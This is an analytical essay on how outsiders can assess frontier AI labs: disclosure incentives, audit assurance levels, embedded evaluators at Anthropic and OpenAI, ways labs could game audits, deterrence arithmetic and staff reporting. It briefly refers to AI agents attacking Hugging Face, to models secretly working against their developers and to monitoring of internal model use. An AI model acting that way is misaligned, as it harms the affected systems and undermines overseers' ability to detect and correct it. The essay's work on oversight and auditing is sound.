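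A lab can escape both penalties by not looking for faults. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that compulsory disclosure can lead sellers to collect less information. For example, a drug company that has to publish everything it learns about side effects may run fewer studies of them. Harsh penalties for concealment could have the same effect on labs, since a lab cannot conceal what it never found. Evaluators should therefore give labs credit for searching for faults, even when the search finds nothing, and mark them down for the time a fault went unnoticed. However, a lab could earn the credit with a superficial search.

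Even a lab with good results may hesitate to publish them if outsiders will expect it to report the same measures next year, when the results might be worse. A fixed reporting schedule that several labs accept in advance would reduce this problem, because a lab would no longer reveal anything by choosing when to start or stop reporting.

One lab's candour can also affect what other labs disclose. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties who each decide what to reveal to the same audience. Under some conditions, when concealment carries a penalty, each party reveals more if the others do. When disclosure carries the penalty, each reveals less if the others reveal more, and additional informants can leave the audience worse off. The model is abstract, but it gives evaluators another reason to put the main penalty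 on concealment. If labs lose marks for candour, one lab's openness could encourage the others to keep quiet.

However, evaluators control only part of what a lab could lose by reporting a fault. The lab can also be sued or lose a customer, and a generous scorecard won't make up for either.

### Whether to keep checkable conditions at all

The best reason to drop checkable conditions is that they can do harm while revealing very little. A pass that raises the probability that a lab is careful from 0.50 to 0.53 is hardly worth having if the lab neglected its security to get it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward for measured work is sometimes zero for this reason. But an evaluator who stops using conditions will still form an opinion of the lab, probably from its reputation or from people who work there. A careless lab would also have less reason to publish anything outsiders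 could later use against it.

An evaluator can also trust an overall judgement of the lab. The best reason to do so is that no list of conditions can anticipate the most important decisions, and the people who make them will know things that outsiders don't. An overall judgement is also harder to game than a list, because the lab can't tell exactly what would satisfy it.

But good character may not be enough. In the comments on *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, one reader objected to relying on frontier labs for safety research during a pause, arguing that people's incentives are part of what makes them suitable for a job. The reader said these labs would have a culture of building ever larger models, and would already have deals in place that would make them rich if they carried on. Tyre replied that his hypothetical lab would have tried to improve those incentives.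 Outsiders can see some of a real lab's incentives, such as who its investors are, but can only guess at its leaders' judgement.

The third possibility is to keep the conditions as a minimum that can disqualify a lab but not vindicate it. The best reason to do this is that failing can be more informative than passing. Suppose a condition is so reasonable that 99% of careful labs meet it, but 80% of careless labs have learned to meet it too. If the probability that a lab is careful again starts at 0.50, a pass raises it only to 0.55, while a failure lowers it to 0.05. A minimum also diverts less effort than a ranking does from work that outsiders can't see.

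Disqualifying a lab for failing a condition works only if careful labs almost never fail it. If 10% of careful labs and 20% of careless labs fail, a failure lowers the probability that a lab is careful only from 0.5 to 0.33, which is not enough to disqualify it. The conditions therefore have to be ones that a careful lab could meet without endangering its security or its business, such as saying publicly whether it kept last year's promises. More ambitious conditions may be worth including, but failing them should count for less.

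A minimum also doesn't help people choose between labs that all fail it or all pass it. When a reader of Tyre's post asked him to score the real companies, another reader guessed that they would all fail every condition, though Anthropic could argue for partial credit on a few. An engineer deciding where to work would need another comparison, such as a range for each lab.

For most people who have only public information, treating the conditions as a minimum is still the best of the three options, because ruling labs out is the one thing the conditions can still do well. If a lab meets every condition, an evaluator can honestly say only that it has not been ruled out. Endorsing the lab would require evidence about its hidden conduct.

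## What access would make the hidden parts checkable, and can labs game that too?

Most of the evidence about a lab's hidden conduct is inside the lab, in usage logs, security records, meeting minutes and the memories of staff. In an audit, an independent party examines this material and reports a conclusion, so outsiders can learn from it without seeing it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that auditors of frontier labs check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

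They do not think labs could achieve the same by publishing more, because many of the details must stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a company certify its own safety under commercial pressure. They also expect public information to become a worse guide, partly because labs may publish less about risks to avoid helping criminals and hostile states.

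Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about their timetable, though the case for access doesn't depend on their motives.

### Auditing a company instead of a model

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and warn that auditors easily end up examining "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". Auditors can therefore show observability bias even with access that the public lacks.

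An auditor might find a lab's main product well controlled and never see an internal research tool with much wider permissions. After the audit, the lab might change a filter or connect the model to a new tool, and the auditor's conclusion would no longer hold. Components that are safe separately might be dangerous when combined. A lab might also protect its public service well but its model weights badly.

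Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a lab's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters because even a secret training run uses chips. If a company's chips did 100 units of work in a month and its records account for only 80, the auditor knows that 20 units went unrecorded. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and say it is technically hard to do well.

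### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, including versions with safety filters off; an organisation chart; a few key staff | Most of what the company says, including that practice matches its documents | Already |
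| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems for months; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing power, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Every model, process and decision for years, with continuous monitoring and access to relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
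| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of the whole infrastructure; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice when they wrote, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, which are small sums for companies that can raise billions.

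The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor can find carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice, but is unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. Much of what has come to light about labs since 2023 looks more like error, haste or neglect than fraud, so AAL-2 audits might have found a good deal of it. They would protect less against a lab that knew what the auditors could see and acted accordingly.

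### What would settle a question about hidden conduct

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. An auditor could test such a claim by drawing sessions at random from the usage logs and looking for each one in the monitoring records. If 1% of sessions went unmonitored, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An AAL-2 auditor could do this with access to those logs, whereas an AAL-1 auditor would mostly have to believe the company. But sampling the logs can't reveal a model that the company left out of them. Finding one would take the full compute accounting of AAL-3.

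For security, the most direct evidence comes from penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. A successful break-in proves that a defence is inadequate, but a failed one shows only that this team did not succeed in the time it had. Brundage and colleagues note that penetration testing is already an established business, and want whoever leads the audit to see the results even if the lab commissioned the test separately. Records of who can reach the model weights would also help, as would an exercise in which a trusted employee tries to smuggle something out. Audits at AAL-2 can reveal basic failures, and at AAL-3 auditors directly verify every important part of a lab's security.

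Board decisions leave minutes, release checklists and records of objections staff raised with their superiors. With these and some interviews, an AAL-2 auditor could confirm whether a lab followed its own procedure before releasing a particular model. At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as the company makes them and can read the related messages. This access matters because people who expect an auditor to read their minutes may write them with the auditor in mind. Even then, an auditor who can establish what directors knew and decided cannot easily judge whether the decision was wise.

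### What labs have let outsiders see so far

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so its timing doesn't depend on release dates. However, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

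The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was narrower and more hurried. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

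In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside Anthropic with continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". The case for such access is that testers who see only the finished model arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

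Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected METR's six-person team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to leave some areas unexamined.

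OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ widely between evaluators.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
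| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or feasibility, and selects the staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards, and probably the monitoring systems | The first phase covers one run and is narrower than METR's own proposal |
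| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators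 and the work itself, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but concluded that the arrangement does not meet the pledge.

These projects should still tell outsiders more about internal deployment than system cards do. Apollo, for instance, will check the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. But none of the four projects covers how well OpenAI guards its model weights or how its board makes decisions, so four favourable reports next year could leave outsiders knowing little more about either.

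### What the law covers

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and so is the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading labs agreed to use independent auditors or evaluators. A lab can therefore end or narrow them. Legal duties would be harder to escape, at least where they cover the relevant conduct.

Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and found that all three fully cover information security. The EU code also fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the two state laws cover them in part. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary that Mondaq published in April 2026. But a rule can cover a risk without giving an independent person the right to inspect the company's records, so this comparison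 shows little about how anyone would discover a violation.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the auditing, because they doubt that public agencies could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. A public body would set standards, inspect the auditors and be able to revoke their accreditation. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

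### How a lab could game an audit

A lab can influence an audit by choosing what the auditor examines. If it offers one training run or one set of tests, the auditor may report on it accurately and still miss the worst problems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they learn more. They say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Some critics go further and want evaluators to turn down any engagement whose limits they cannot disclose.

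Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the project, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Outsiders will then see any refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason to agree. This remedy is easy but partial, because an evaluator can ask only for things it knows or suspects exist.

The lab may also influence what the public reads. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affected its conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for weaknesses attackers could exploit. But if a report appears only after the fix, readers may not learn how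 long the problem lasted unless the evaluator records it.

Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend, because it applies to systems that other outsiders cannot test. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some directors should see them. Outsiders would then have to trust the committee to act on them.

Labs can also influence evaluators by paying them. The experiment in Gujarat suggested that auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect neither choose nor pay them. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other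 significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client's fees, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy as a business partner.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although labs supply access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking OpenAI's money for its pilot either. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on access to labs may still worry about losing it. Evaluators also need funding from elsewhere, which may keep their teams small. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a lab they audit, limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from any one client, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than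 the lab would have to fund the audit. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026.

Labs can also game written criteria. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This makes the conclusions clearer, but it also encourages developers to make claims that are easy to support. For example, a lab could claim that it monitors 99% of internal sessions without saying whether the monitor recognises dangerous behaviour.

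Brundage and colleagues suggest several precautions against this kind of gaming. Auditors should choose their own measures and write down their criteria for success before seeing the results. Labs should promise not to look at auditors' private tests or train models on them, and auditors can plant distinctive markers in the tests to check later whether a lab broke that promise. Auditors should also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses. These precautions protect tests of models better than they protect judgements about management, because interview questions can't be kept secret once staff have answered them.

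### When an inspection deters

Inspections change a lab's conduct only if cutting corners becomes more costly than it is worth. Suppose cutting a particular corner gains the lab g. An inspector comes with probability p and finds the fault with probability d, and a discovered fault costs the lab F. The lab then expects to lose p × d × F, so cutting the corner doesn't pay if

p × d × F > g

With g = 2, d = 0.5 and F = 20, the expected loss is 10p, so the chance of an inspection must exceed 0.2.

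Announcing the dates undermines this even if the number of inspections stays the same. Suppose the inspector has a one-in-four chance of coming each week, decided by a random draw. The lab's expected loss from cutting the corner is then 2.5 every week, more than the 2 it would gain, so it behaves properly. If the inspector comes just as often but announces the week, the lab behaves properly that week and gains 2 in each of the other three without any risk. The problem is limited to conduct that a lab can change quickly, which excludes most of its security.

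Weak penalties can make inspections useless. If the penalty F falls from 20 to 5, the inspection probability p has to exceed 0.8 to deter the lab. If F is 4 or less, even certain inspection does not deter the lab, because the inspector finds only half the faults. A narrow scope has a similar effect. If the lab keeps inspectors away from the places where faults are likely and the detection rate d falls to 0.1, F has to exceed 100 to deter the lab when p is 0.2.

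Mistakes by inspectors also weaken deterrence. If inspectors wrongly blame 20% of the well-behaved labs they inspect, and the penalty is the same, good behaviour reduces a lab's expected penalty by less. The condition becomes p × (0.5 − 0.2) × 20 > 2, so p has to exceed one third. Letting companies correct factual errors in a draft, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, therefore helps deterrence as well as fairness, provided companies can't remove true findings.

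The penalty is probably the weakest part of the current arrangements for embedded evaluators. A bad report could embarrass a lab or help someone sue it, but the evaluators cannot fine a lab or stop a training run. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The gain from cutting corners may also be very large in a close race. If skipping a month of monitoring were worth 50 to a lab, the penalty F would have to exceed 100 to deter it, even if an inspection were certain and found half of all faults.

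The calculation also applies only to deliberate choices. Anthropic did not know that its test machines were connected to the internet, so no penalty could have deterred it from connecting them. An inspector might still have found the mistake sooner, and a penalty for failing to search the test records might have led Anthropic to search them earlier.

### Reports from staff

Employees see what happens when no inspector is there, and a lab can't schedule their reports. In the original example, with g = 2, d = 0.5 and F = 20, a 10% chance of an inspection is too small to deter the lab. If there is also a separate 6% chance that an employee exposes the fault, the total chance of discovery rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.94), or about 10.7%, and the expected loss of 2.14 is just enough to deter it. Even when the lab knows that no inspector is coming, employees can deter it on their own if the chance of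 a report exceeds 10%.

OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo makes this kind of check harder. NPR reports that if employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from talks with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says evaluators may ask to speak to other employees. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that a question remains.

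Requiring confirmation has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken, bear a grudge or have incomplete information. But an evaluator could check a complaint against logs and emails without telling the company who made it. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem will probably hesitate to raise it through a process that involves those managers.

A dispute in October 2026 may have made employees more cautious. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages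 to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees with such fears are less likely to make a report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees to reach auditors, and rewards for people who reveal what a company has hidden. At AAL-4, this would include rewards for disclosing unrecorded use of computing power. A reward might persuade someone to come forward despite the risk to their career, but it could also attract weak or dishonest claims that auditors would have to spend time checking.

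### Whether access makes labs less secure

The most serious objection to this access is that it creates new ways for secrets to leak. Evaluators who can reach model weights, training methods or unfixed weaknesses become targets for spies and criminals. A firm that works for several labs is an especially attractive target, and its mistakes can affect more than one of them. Irregular's misconfigured tests, for example, led to breaches at four labs.

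Brundage and colleagues accept that deep access can expose a lab to leaks, theft and sabotage. Their remedies include having auditors work on site, giving them secured devices, and splitting sensitive work so that no team sees everything. Companies already use similar arrangements during mergers, when a few people may examine confidential information if they stay out of related business decisions. Researchers have also developed software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models outside normal use.

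Security measures can weaken an audit. If an evaluator works on a device that the lab supplies and monitors, the lab may be able to see which files he opens and what he is looking for. An independent specialist could check the device and keep its activity records where the lab's managers cannot read them, though that would give one more person access.

The security objection is strong when an evaluator wants to take a copy of a model off-site, but much weaker when the evaluator wants to read old minutes or talk to an engineer about a past release. Many questions about board decisions don't require access to model weights, and a lab could open most of the relevant records without making its models easier to steal.
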